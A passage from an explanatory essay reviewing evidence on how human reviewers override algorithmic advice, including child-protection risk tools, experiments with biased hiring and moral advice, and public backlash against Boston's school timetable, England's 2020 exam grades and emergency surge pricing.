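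They also looked at what happened after an investigation. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were about 3.5 percentage points more likely than those involving white children to lead to a child's removal from home within three months. The tool cut that gap by 1.7 points in their preferred analysis, which used abuse reports as a comparison group because the county investigates those regardless of the score. This estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Cases in which the county declined to investigate but removed the child within six months also fell, by 22 percent for white families and 11 percent for Black families. However, if officials remove Black children too readily, removals are a poor measure of which children were in danger.

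### Were these overrides moral?

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine hotline workers and four supervisors in 2021. Many of the reasons they heard for not following the scores were about accuracy, so the workers do not seem to have narrowed the gap only by refusing to act on scores they thought unjust.

Six workers and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they didn't. If a family pays for private therapy, the county has no record of it. Workers also distrusted some of the reports behind the scores. One was handling a case in which a divorced couple had reported each other three times, and nobody had substantiated any of the reports. A worker who discounts a score for reasons like these is making a factual override, because she thinks the child is safer than the score indicates.

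Workers also disagreed with the choice to predict a child's chance of removal within two years. They thought it had little to do with immediate safety, which they cared about and asked callers about, for example whether there was food in the fridge or sheets on the children's beds. Because the tool didn't account for immediate safety, a worker could override the score on moral grounds even when the prediction was right.

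In one case, a caller reported a mother for withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool recommended against investigating, but the worker planned to override it because the allegation was serious and somebody had made a similar one before. The worker called the score too low, but the tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and the girl's chance of removal may really have been low. If the worker would have wanted an investigation anyway, because a child shouldn't have to go without her medicine, the reason for the override was moral, even though the objection sounded factual.

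Another case fits neither category well. A family had a score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so the worker saw no use in an investigation. An investigation could be useless even if the prediction was right. The override would be on moral grounds only if the worker also thought that a pointless investigation would wrong the family.

Adjustments for race are the hardest to classify as factual corrections or moral objections. Five workers said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. One imagined a caller reporting a Black family because the parents swore at their children. If such reports push up a family's score, discounting the score corrects a factual error. But if officials are also too quick to remove Black children, the score might predict removals very well, and a worker who refused to act on it would be objecting to the injustice of those removals. One worker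 came close to this objection by pointing out that the agency's own involvement raises the chance of removal.

A supervisor said the narrower racial gap was "not the intention, just the outcome." Overrides made for factual reasons can have morally welcome effects, so researchers can't infer workers' motives from the narrower gap. The interviews aren't conclusive about motives either, because they took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers showed workers figures on the racial gap before asking how they tried to be fair.

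### A randomized trial in Colorado

None of the Allegheny studies could assign the tool at random. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, did so in a large Colorado county with a similar tool, which also scored children from 1 to 20 on their risk of removal. The tool had no default and made no recommendations. Teams of about five workers discussed each report until they agreed on what to do. They could look up the score only for randomly selected households. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

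Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time (*p* = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with mistreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The statistical evidence is borderline, but hospital visits are a better measure of harm than the agency's own later decisions.

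Teams with the tool did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. But the children they chose not to investigate came to less harm than the equivalent children in the control group, a difference that measuring only adherence would miss. The teams with the tool were apparently better at picking out who needed a visit.

In their notes, teams with the score wrote more about siblings, custody, and what was new in a family's situation. Grimon and Mills think the score gave them a quick summary of the family's past and let them focus more on the current allegation, which the tool didn't take into account. Something similar might explain why Allegheny workers investigated more high-risk families even when the tool showed the wrong score.

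The trial had no algorithm-only group, because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead simulated a rule that investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favor, that the children only the workers would have investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. Teams with the tool still did slightly better under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's claim that people and algorithm together would outperform automation is therefore too strong with respect to harm to children.

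The simulated rule would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated on their own. Without the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and with it the gap nearly disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the trial can't establish much about Black children.

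Grimon and Mills also considered whether a default like Allegheny's would have helped. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, but only 0.1 with it. A default would therefore have added little once workers could see the score. In Allegheny, however, the default seems to account for much of the tool's effect, perhaps because a worker and a supervisor there usually handle a report without discussing it with a team.

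## Whether reviewers notice and resist unethical advice

Nobody designed the child protection tools in Pennsylvania and Colorado to treat one group of families worse than another, so studies of those tools can't show how reviewers respond to plainly unfair advice. In experiments, researchers can give people unfair advice on purpose and see whether they reject it. Participants have mostly followed unfair advice about as readily as fair advice, in one case after an explicit warning.

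### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory tool

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this on people who hire or lend for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants whose performance they could measure. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for a job. Each also received a "loan" of about €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.

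The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had grades from a fair model and a third from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told everyone with a model which kind it was and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These users could also see that it strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

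The warning made no detectable difference. The professionals followed the generic model as much as the fair one, though they followed neither very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

Discrimination still affected professionals' decisions even though their adherence to the recommendations was low. Professionals working alone favored women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favored women but still favored Germans. With the generic model, they favored men and Germans.

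Reviewers who reject most of a tool's advice can still pass on its bias, because following even a little of the advice can reverse a small preference. In an invented example, professionals working alone choose the woman in 52 of 100 mixed pairs, and a model recommends the man in 80 of them. If the professionals follow the model in one pair out of ten and otherwise choose as before, they pick the woman in about 49 pairs (0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 20).

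Rejecting the generic hiring model because it was discriminatory would have been a moral override rather than a factual one. On the applicants' data, the generic model was right 91 percent of the time and the fair one 85 percent. The researchers had too few applicants to set some aside for a separate test, so both figures may be too high. Still, gender and nationality seem to have improved the predictions, so a professional who refused to use them had reason to expect lower pay. Professionals followed the two models equally on average, but some may still have accepted lower expected pay to avoid discriminating, while others followed the generic model more closely because it was more accurate.

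Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest another explanation. They could tell their own biases apart from their employer's and society's, but they saw it as their job to represent the employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation. So some professionals may have noticed the unfairness and decided that it wasn't their job to correct it, although interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common that is.

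EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends training, clearer guidelines and giving reviewers data on their own decisions. If a tool explicitly uses nationality, removing that factor would be simpler and more reliable than asking many loan officers to correct for it in each application.

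### Biased advice without a warning

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied racially biased advice without telling participants it was biased. They analyzed the choices of 528 Americans recruited online, each of whom screened résumés for up to four jobs. For each job, a participant saw five invented male candidates: two white men, two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) and one unqualified man included as an attention check. The four qualified résumés were about equally good. Participants had four minutes to pick three men to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

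Participants screened résumés for the first job without advice. For the other three, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. For the moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates, and either copied those rates or reversed them. The severe version recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. The results for well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, were as follows:

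| Advice | Recommendations favoring white men | Participants who picked mostly white men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately for white men | 74% | 75% |
| Severely for white men | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white men | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against white men | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted slightly when the bias was severe and not at all when it was moderate. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because the researchers had dropped the 15 percent of trials in which someone chose the unqualified man. Even participants who rated the recommendations as low quality were 45 percentage points less likely to pick mostly white men for a well-paid job when the advice was severely biased against white men.

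These results are weak evidence that participants would pass over a better candidate because software recommended someone else, since the candidates were equally good and following the advice was a reasonable way to break a tie. The bias was also nearly impossible for them to notice. Each participant saw severely biased advice for only one job, and a fair tool that picked two of the four qualified men at random would pick both white men one time in six. Somebody who looked at all the recommendations together would have spotted the pattern immediately. Reviewers who each see only a few cases will struggle to catch this kind of unfairness, even if they mean well.

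The equally matched candidates probably also help explain why Wilson and colleagues found much closer adherence to the tool's advice than the Joint Research Centre did. The professionals in the Centre's study chose between applicants who differed in age, education and income, and they had just written down which of these they cared about, so they had their own reasons to disagree with the tool.

Before screening résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test first seemed to make people about 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the effect needs to be tested in another experiment before it could justify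 buying the training.

### Selective adherence

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) use the term "selective adherence" for following advice when it fits what one already believed or preferred and rejecting it otherwise. A prejudiced reviewer might therefore follow unfair advice that matches her prejudice and override fair advice that conflicts with it. This would be worse than ordinary automation bias because the software would make her prejudice look objective. Gaudeul and colleagues cite several studies that suggest people adhere selectively, including one in which public officials trusted recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment.

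The term covers two patterns that are easy to confuse. People may follow a tool more often because they already agreed with it, or the tool may change their decisions more when they already agree with it. Suppose Alice and Bruno are hiring managers. Without software, when choosing between a man and a woman, Alice picks the man 60 percent of the time and Bruno 40 percent. A tool that always recommends the man then raises both figures by 10 points, to 70 and 50. Alice now follows the tool more often than Bruno, but only because she already agreed with it more often. If the tool had raised Alice's figure by 15 points and Bruno's by 5, it would have influenced Alice more and widened the gap between them.

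The European professionals resembled the first version of Alice and Bruno. Their preferences affected whom they chose, and they overrode the fair model partly to get the applicants they liked. But their preferences affected their choices no more with either model than without one. The researchers had worried that prejudiced people might treat fair grades as a baseline and adjust them more precisely in favor of their own group, but they found no sign of this.

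Wilson and colleagues also found little selective adherence. Neither participants' scores on the implicit association test nor their stated beliefs about race and status helped predict how they responded to the advice. In an exploratory analysis, people who said the recommendations weren't important to them showed the opposite pattern. Severely biased advice changed their decisions by an average of only 4 points when it fit common stereotypes, but by 49 when it went against them. These people may have welcomed a reason to choose candidates whom others might overlook, but the researchers didn't test that.

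What a bank should fix depends on which of the two patterns holds. If a tool pushes all officers in the same direction, correcting it removes its influence but leaves the officers' existing prejudices. If officers follow its advice selectively, even a perfect tool will have uneven effects, and the bank needs to examine which officers override which recommendations.

### Do explanations help?

Many tools show why they made a recommendation, often by highlighting the data that counted most. If a loan officer could see that a score depended heavily on an applicant's nationality, she might know to reject the score. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested a version of this idea on 600 people recruited online.

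Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a bonus for every right answer. Each biography came with an AI recommendation. Eight recommendations were right and six were wrong, and every mistake followed a gender stereotype. The AI labeled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. One group saw only the recommendations, a second also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", and a third also saw highlighted words related to gender, such as "she" or "husband". The highlighting came from two real models that relied on different words but gave the same 14 recommendations.

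People who saw gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 among people who saw job-related words. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that they were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it. But they rejected right recommendations as well as wrong ones. Their accuracy was 58 percent, compared with 57 percent for people who saw job-related words and 59 percent for people who saw no explanation. These differences could easily be due to chance. Always following the AI would have been 57 percent accurate.

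Highlighting gendered words did make one error rate more equal between women and men. Without explanations, participants mislabeled 41 percent of the women professors as teachers and 22 percent of the men, a gap of 19 points. With the highlighting, the gap fell to about 10 points because participants mislabeled fewer women and more men.

Whether that counts as progress depends on what was wrong with the original advice. Suppose a recruiter wrongly excludes four qualified women and two qualified men from a search, then changes her method and wrongly excludes three of each. If the injustice was that women bore more of the errors, she has corrected it. But one more man has lost a chance he deserved, and she still makes six errors, so she is no better at recognizing a professor. Schoeffer and colleagues are right to distinguish redistributing errors from improving judgment.

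More seriously, the explanation was a poor guide to unfairness. Both models made identical recommendations, so they treated women equally badly, but participants trusted the one that displayed job-related words. Seeing those words even led them to follow the stereotypes more closely than they did without an explanation. A company that wanted to hide a tool's bias could therefore display only neutral-looking reasons, and reviewers would probably override it less.

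### A more hopeful result, and some doubts about it

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They explained the AI's fairness with a chart that showed how biased it was, against which ethnic group, and which data contributed to the bias. Forty-eight Americans recruited online decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles the researchers had adapted from Florida criminal records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and the chart.

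The researchers measured unfairness as the absolute difference between a participant's accuracy for one group and for the other. For Black and white candidates, this difference averaged 27 points when participants worked alone, 17 with plain advice and 11 with the charts. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent.

This comparison is flawed because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with plain advice and 32 with charts, and smaller samples produce larger differences by chance. A person working alone judges four Black and four white candidates, so getting three right in one group and two in the other makes a difference of 25 points. If an even-handed person has a 60 percent chance of getting each case right, the expected differences for the three conditions are about 27, 19 and 14 points, which is very close to what the researchers found.

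Daish and colleagues say they found in a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers had no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. The difference between men and women also shrank, from 24 points to 17 and then 11, although the charts were only about ethnicity, and chance would also produce that pattern.

Participants did get better at one thing, deciding whom to refuse parole. On average, 45 percent of the people they refused when working alone had gone on to reoffend, compared with 63 percent when they had the charts. But half of the candidates were reoffenders and participants got 60 percent of cases right, so more than half of all their refusals must have been right. The 45 percent average was probably low because some participants refused parole in only one or two of their eight cases, or in none.

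The charts also couldn't have helped anyone spot a bad recommendation, because the researchers generated them at random to control how much bias participants saw. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know why the charts would make people fairer. A better test would give everyone the same number of cases in each condition and use charts that describe a real tool.

The two experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One measured the difference in specific mistakes across hundreds of people who saw the same 14 biographies, while the other measured differences within individual people who saw unequal numbers of cases. Explanations left overall accuracy roughly unchanged in both.

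Explanations may also change how much evidence a reviewer demands. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), Benk and Miller asked 290 people in Britain whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two situations apart from how readily the person says yes. If *H* is the share of real themes that someone accepts, *F* is the share of false themes that the person accepts, and *Z* converts each share to a position on a bell curve, then

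sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

AI recommendations lowered participants' thresholds without changing their accuracy, and the estimated drop was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Knowing more about this kind of puzzle made people better at it but didn't stop their thresholds from dropping.

A welfare office that looks only at accuracy would miss a change in how readily its investigators accuse people. Suppose it investigates 100 people who committed fraud and 100 who didn't, and its investigators have a sensitivity of 1. With a threshold of 0.2, they accuse 62 of the guilty and 24 of the innocent. With a threshold of −0.2, they accuse 76 of the guilty and 38 of the innocent. They make 62 mistakes either way, but with the lower threshold they accuse 14 more innocent people.

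Participants who got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI. But they took about 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for people who got only a recommendation, and a busy office might not accept the extra time.

### When the advice is about right and wrong

A reviewer who thinks a recommendation is unethical has to rely on her own moral judgment. That judgment is a weak safeguard if a machine's advice can change it, because she may sincerely come to approve of the recommendation.

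Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2021), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, asked 1,593 Americans to imagine a choice between a friend and a stranger. Some played a recruiter who thought the stranger was the better applicant but felt an obligation to the friend. Others played a prosecutor deciding whose firm to raid, or an official deciding who would get the next place on a waiting list for kidneys. An adviser told them that favoring the friend was ethically acceptable, or that it wasn't. The researchers varied who the adviser was:

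| Adviser | Favored the friend when told it was unacceptable | Favored the friend when told it was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 21% | 32% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 15% | 36% |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% |

Participants ignored moral advice from a criminal but were influenced by advice from an algorithm that imitated criminals. About three-quarters said they would have made the same judgment without any advice, while more than half thought most other people would not have.

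The comparison with the human criminal is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers ran those conditions after the algorithm ones instead of randomly assigning people across all of them. The advice was also never outrageous. Reasonable people disagree about what we owe our friends, so someone who changed her mind didn't necessarily make a mistake. The experiment does show that describing an algorithm's dubious origins, a kind of transparency many AI ethics guidelines recommend, didn't stop people from taking its advice.

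### Distrusting a machine's morals and following it anyway

Bigman and Gray's participants disliked machines making moral decisions but were mostly happy for a computer to advise a doctor. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) put 428 people recruited online in charge of simulated drones, with advice from a human expert in one part of the experiment and an AI in another. Some participants had to shoot down a terrorist's drone over one of three places, knowing that the wreckage might kill people there. Others had to choose where to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory.

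A typical rescue problem offered an 83 percent chance of saving 34 people, a 51 percent chance of saving 87 or a 48 percent chance of saving 92. The first option is the most likely to work, but it saves only about 28 people on average, compared with about 44 for either of the others. Each adviser recommended the safest option half the time and the one with the best average the other half, so neither ever gave clearly bad advice. Participants had 30 seconds to decide.

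Participants trusted the AI's abilities more than the human's (5.7 against 5.2 on the researchers' scale) but its morals less (4.5 against 5.0). They also held the AI much less responsible for the deaths. In the second of four rounds, they rejected the AI's advice more often than the human's (55 percent against 49), though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the last two rounds, they rejected the AI's advice less often (39 and 38 percent, against 46 and 43 for the human's). The safest reading is that people followed the two about equally, and that moral distrust of the AI had no visible effect on whether they followed its advice.

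It also made little difference whether the adviser made a suggestion or made a decision that participants could veto. Everyone knew they were ultimately responsible, and half a minute may be too short for the difference to matter.

### Persuasion or conformity?

There are good and bad reasons to change one's mind after hearing advice. A judge is doing her job when a strong argument persuades her to be lenient, but she has stopped exercising judgment if she agrees because disagreeing is awkward.

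People seem to follow bad advice partly because disagreeing feels awkward, at least in simple tasks. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, gave 1,445 online workers images that they could classify well by themselves. A substantial share followed the AI's recommendation when it was wrong, partly because they felt uncomfortable disagreeing with it. They conformed less when they thought their decisions had large real-world effects. Classifying images isn't a moral question, so this is only indirect evidence about moral overrides.

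*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people conform to an AI's answers to moral dilemmas. The study adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity experiments, in which people agreed with a group that was obviously wrong. The 165 participants, recruited in Russia, answered 18 questions, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some first heard actors on a video call all give the same answer. Others heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI, and for part of this group the voice added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the questions, the actors or the voice gave answers that most people would reject.

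The voice that gave reasons influenced people more than the voice that only gave answers, and nearly as much as the actors did. But the paper describes its measure of conformity confusingly. The researchers calculated how far each person's answers were from those of a control group that heard no advice, and they treated a smaller distance as more conformity. Since they had designed the advice to contradict the control group, conforming should have increased the distance. Until they clear this up, the result deserves little weight.

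Even if the result holds up, it doesn't show whether people conformed or were persuaded. The voice offered reasons such as minimizing harm, and participants might have found them convincing. Researchers could test this by printing the same reasons on a card without saying where they came from. If the card changed as many answers as the voice, the reasons would explain the effect. The convict experiment comes closer to isolating the adviser's influence because its advisers gave no reasons.

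### Lay participants and imaginary cases

Most of this evidence comes from people who don't make such decisions for a living, in cases where nobody's job or freedom was at stake:

| Study | Participants | Decision | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 hiring and banking professionals | Choosing real people by their recorded traits | A few euros for the decider and the applicant |
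| Wilson and colleagues | 528 lay people | Invented résumés | Nothing |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | 600 lay people | Real biographies | A bonus of 5 pence per right answer |
| Daish and colleagues | 48 lay people | Altered criminal records | Nothing |
| Krügel and colleagues | 1,593 lay people | Imagined dilemmas | Nothing |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | 428 lay people | Simulated drone missions | Nothing |
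| Venerina and colleagues | 165 lay people | Imagined dilemmas | Nothing |

Higher stakes might make people more independent, as they did for the workers classifying images. The professionals, who had money at stake and whose choices affected what real people earned, were also among the least obedient participants in any of these experiments. But they had only a few euros at stake, and they differed from the other participants in too many other ways to attribute their independence to the money.

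There isn't much evidence that experience helps. People who had hired or managed employees responded to biased résumé advice in much the same way as people who hadn't.

The lay experiments probably make resistance look easier than it is, because an online participant can reject a recommendation without explaining the decision to a manager or worrying about whether their contract will be renewed.

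## Social acceptability as a reason for correction

Members of the public can get an algorithm's recommendations rejected even when nobody has assigned them to review it. In 2017, angry parents got Boston to drop a computer-made school timetable, and in 2020 students and their families got all four nations of the United Kingdom to abandon their grading models. These protests changed the rule for everybody, whereas a loan officer or a judge changes one case at a time.

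Officials gave in largely because the public wouldn't tolerate the results. Social acceptability is whether the people affected and the wider public will tolerate a decision or the way an organization reached it. A decision can be acceptable without being right. Suppose a welfare office's software underpays former prisoners by $20 a month, and voters who hear about it don't object. The public tolerates the underpayment, but it is still unjust.

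A decision can also be defensible but socially unacceptable. Suppose a hospital's software recommends spending $1 million on equipment that will probably save five lives, rather than on a transplant for one child whose picture has been in the local paper. Many people would be appalled, even though there is a serious case for buying the equipment.

### Repugnance and taboo trade-offs

The economist Alvin Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, argues that other people's distaste for a trade can limit a market as much as technology does, even when the people trading would gain. In 1998, for example, Californians voted 60 to 40 to ban restaurants from serving horsemeat, although those who objected to it could already choose not to eat it.

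Designers can sometimes work around the distaste. Most people object to buying and selling kidneys, but Roth and his colleagues helped set up exchanges for patients whose willing donors have the wrong blood type. Two such patients swap donors, and each gets a compatible kidney. The transplant community accepted this because no money changes hands.

Roth treats repugnance as a fact that designers have to deal with, but that doesn't make it a reliable guide to what is wrong. Many societies once found lending at interest repugnant, and Americans once bought and sold slaves openly.

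*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) partly explains what angers people. Communities treat some values, such as life or justice, as sacred, meaning too important to trade for anything ordinary. Paying someone to clean a house is a routine trade-off. Weighing a child's life against money is a taboo trade-off, because it sets a price on something sacred. Choosing which of two children to save is a tragic trade-off, because both lives are sacred.

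In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. Some read that he could pay $1 million for a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or spend the money on equipment and doctors' salaries. Others read that he had one liver and two dying boys. The researchers also varied whether Robert decided easily or after long thought, and measured participants' outrage on a scale from 1 to 7:

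| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Money or Johnny: spends it on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Money or Johnny: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or another boy: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Johnny or another boy: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

People thought better of Robert for agonizing over a choice between two children, but worse of him for agonizing over a choice between a child and money, even if he ended up saving the child.

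This is awkward for software that optimizes a schedule or a budget, because its designers usually have to put everything on one scale. A human planner can trade children's sleep against bus costs without stating how much weight each gets, but a programmer has to write the weights down. Publishing them might then make people angrier.

Outrage also depends on how the choice is described. According to the abstract of *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), people often go along with a taboo trade-off once it is presented as routine or tragic. If the hospital in the earlier example said that its equipment would save five other children, the same purchase might cause much less anger.

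### Boston's school timetable

Boston's old school timetable gave white children better hours. In elementary schools, 10 percent of white students started before 8 a.m., compared with 31 percent of Black and 27 percent of Latino students, according to GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017). The district also wanted high schools to start later, since teenagers do better with more sleep, but it had to start elementary schools earlier to avoid spending more on buses.

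Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote software to find a schedule that would meet these goals, spread good start times evenly between racial groups and get young children home before dark. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports that their plan changed 84 percent of start times. About 54 percent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most popular time. Under the old timetable, 39 percent of white students did, and they were the only group for whom this slot was the most common.

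The district had consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff, but it hadn't made clear how the plan would affect each family. When it released the new times in December 2017, some parents found that their child's school would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Others had children on three different bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and protesters held signs such as "Families over algorithms". Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five, told the school committee that she couldn't afford the after-school care she would need if school ended earlier.

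Families had no way to get a single school's start time changed. WBUR's *BPS Reschedules Start Times, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that the district suggested after-school programs, letters to employers or a transfer to another school, but did not offer to rerun the computer program for one school. Parents who wanted a different time therefore had to oppose the whole schedule.

On December 22 the superintendent withdrew the new bell times. He wrote in a letter, printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the changes had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended. The district kept the software's new bus routes, which saved it an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, but gave up as much as $15 million in further savings.

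The MIT team noticed that most of the critics came from wealthier parts of the city. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, because poorer households have less flexibility and would find it harder to adjust. A wish among well-off white families to defend their advantage may therefore explain only part of the opposition.

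The plan's racial equality also had a drawback for the families it was supposed to help, because more Black and Latino children would have had early starts. Just under half of the elementary students in every racial group would have started before 8 a.m. That would have closed the gap, mainly by giving many more white children early starts.

Families wanted the plan to give more weight to their existing routines. In that sense, their protest exposed an objective the designers had neglected. The Regulatory Review points out that the MIT team could have rerun the software with more weight on stability, though the result would have been less equal.

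### England's exam grades

British ministers cancelled the summer exams of 2020 because of the coronavirus. A-level grades help determine which universities English students get into, so Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to find another way to award them. It asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have achieved and to rank the students in each subject.

*Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) explains why Ofqual didn't simply use teachers' estimates. The estimates would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest grade, from 7.7 percent to 13.9 percent in one year. A student with an optimistic teacher would also have got a higher grade than an equally good student with a strict one. Ofqual wanted a grade to mean the same thing at every school and about the same as in earlier years.

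For all but the smallest classes, its model worked roughly like this:

1. Take the school's past results in the subject.
2. Adjust them if this year's students did better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams.
3. Hand out the resulting grades in the order of the teacher's ranking.

Suppose 20 students took chemistry at a school where one in ten usually got an A or better, and this year's group looked no stronger than usual. The top two students would get As, and the third would get a B however good she was. Past results are an unreliable guide for very small classes, so the model gave more weight to the teacher's estimates there. Those estimates tended to be generous, so these students benefited.

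Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review* reported that almost 40 percent of teachers' assessments in England came down by at least one grade. Ofqual had tested the model on the previous year's results and found that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it predicted more than 90 percent of students' grades to within one grade. An error of one grade can still make a student lose a university place.

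Many people also believed that the model had put poorer students at a disadvantage. According to *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a report by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, the regulators' analyses showed that gaps between groups had not widened. However, keeping gaps the same size is a modest goal, and it doesn't address the complaint of a talented student at a school with poor past results. A grade is supposed to reflect what that student achieved, so the objection to judging people on group statistics, which is fairly weak for loans, is strong here.

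Ofqual expected appeals to deal with individual mistakes, and few people had checked individual grades before results day. But the protests moved much faster than appeals could. FE Week's *Confirmed* recounts that the education secretary ruled out a U-turn on a Saturday and the government made one two days later. *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020) announced that every student would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

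When Wales followed Scotland in switching to teachers' grades, its education minister said that "given decisions elsewhere, the balance of fairness" now favored teachers' grades, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. If Scottish students had more generous grades, Welsh students competing with them for university places would lose out. A public reaction in one country can therefore change what is fair in another.

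The correction brought back the problem the model was meant to solve. Students whose teachers had followed the instructions strictly now competed, without any way of knowing it, with students whose teachers had been generous. Ofqual told the House of Commons Education Committee that its approach had improved fairness, even though people didn't find the level of fairness acceptable.

Taylor also argued that a "better" algorithm would not have been much more acceptable, according to Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results ‘impossible task', says Ofqual chair*. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the four UK nations used somewhat different models and none won public confidence. But all four relied on schools' past results for at least some qualifications, so we can't tell from their failure how people would have reacted to a model that ignored a school's history.

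### Surge pricing in emergencies

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber use software that raises fares when passengers outnumber drivers. Suppose 300 people want a ride at the usual $20, but only 100 drivers are working. At $50, half the passengers give up and 50 more drivers start work, so all 150 remaining passengers get a ride.

People may complain about surge pricing on a Saturday night, but they find it much worse in an emergency. In December 2014, Uber's fares in central Sydney rose to several times their normal level while a gunman held hostages in a café and people nearby tried to leave. After an outcry, the company offered free rides out of the area and refunded passengers it had already charged. Earlier that year, it had agreed with New York's attorney general to cap its fares during emergencies, which changed the pricing rule in advance instead of correcting individual charges afterward,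 as the Sydney refunds did.

The anger probably had little to do with software. Roth notes that after a disaster, people often think it is fine to sell supplies at the old price but repugnant to raise it. He cites a 1986 study by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, in which 82 percent of respondents thought it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm.

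Raising the fare above $20 gives more people a ride only if it brings more drivers quickly. An economist who assumes it will could reply that the public is wrong to object, because 150 people would get a ride instead of 100. But some drivers may not want to drive toward a siege at any price, and if no extra drivers come, the same 100 seats go to whoever can pay most.

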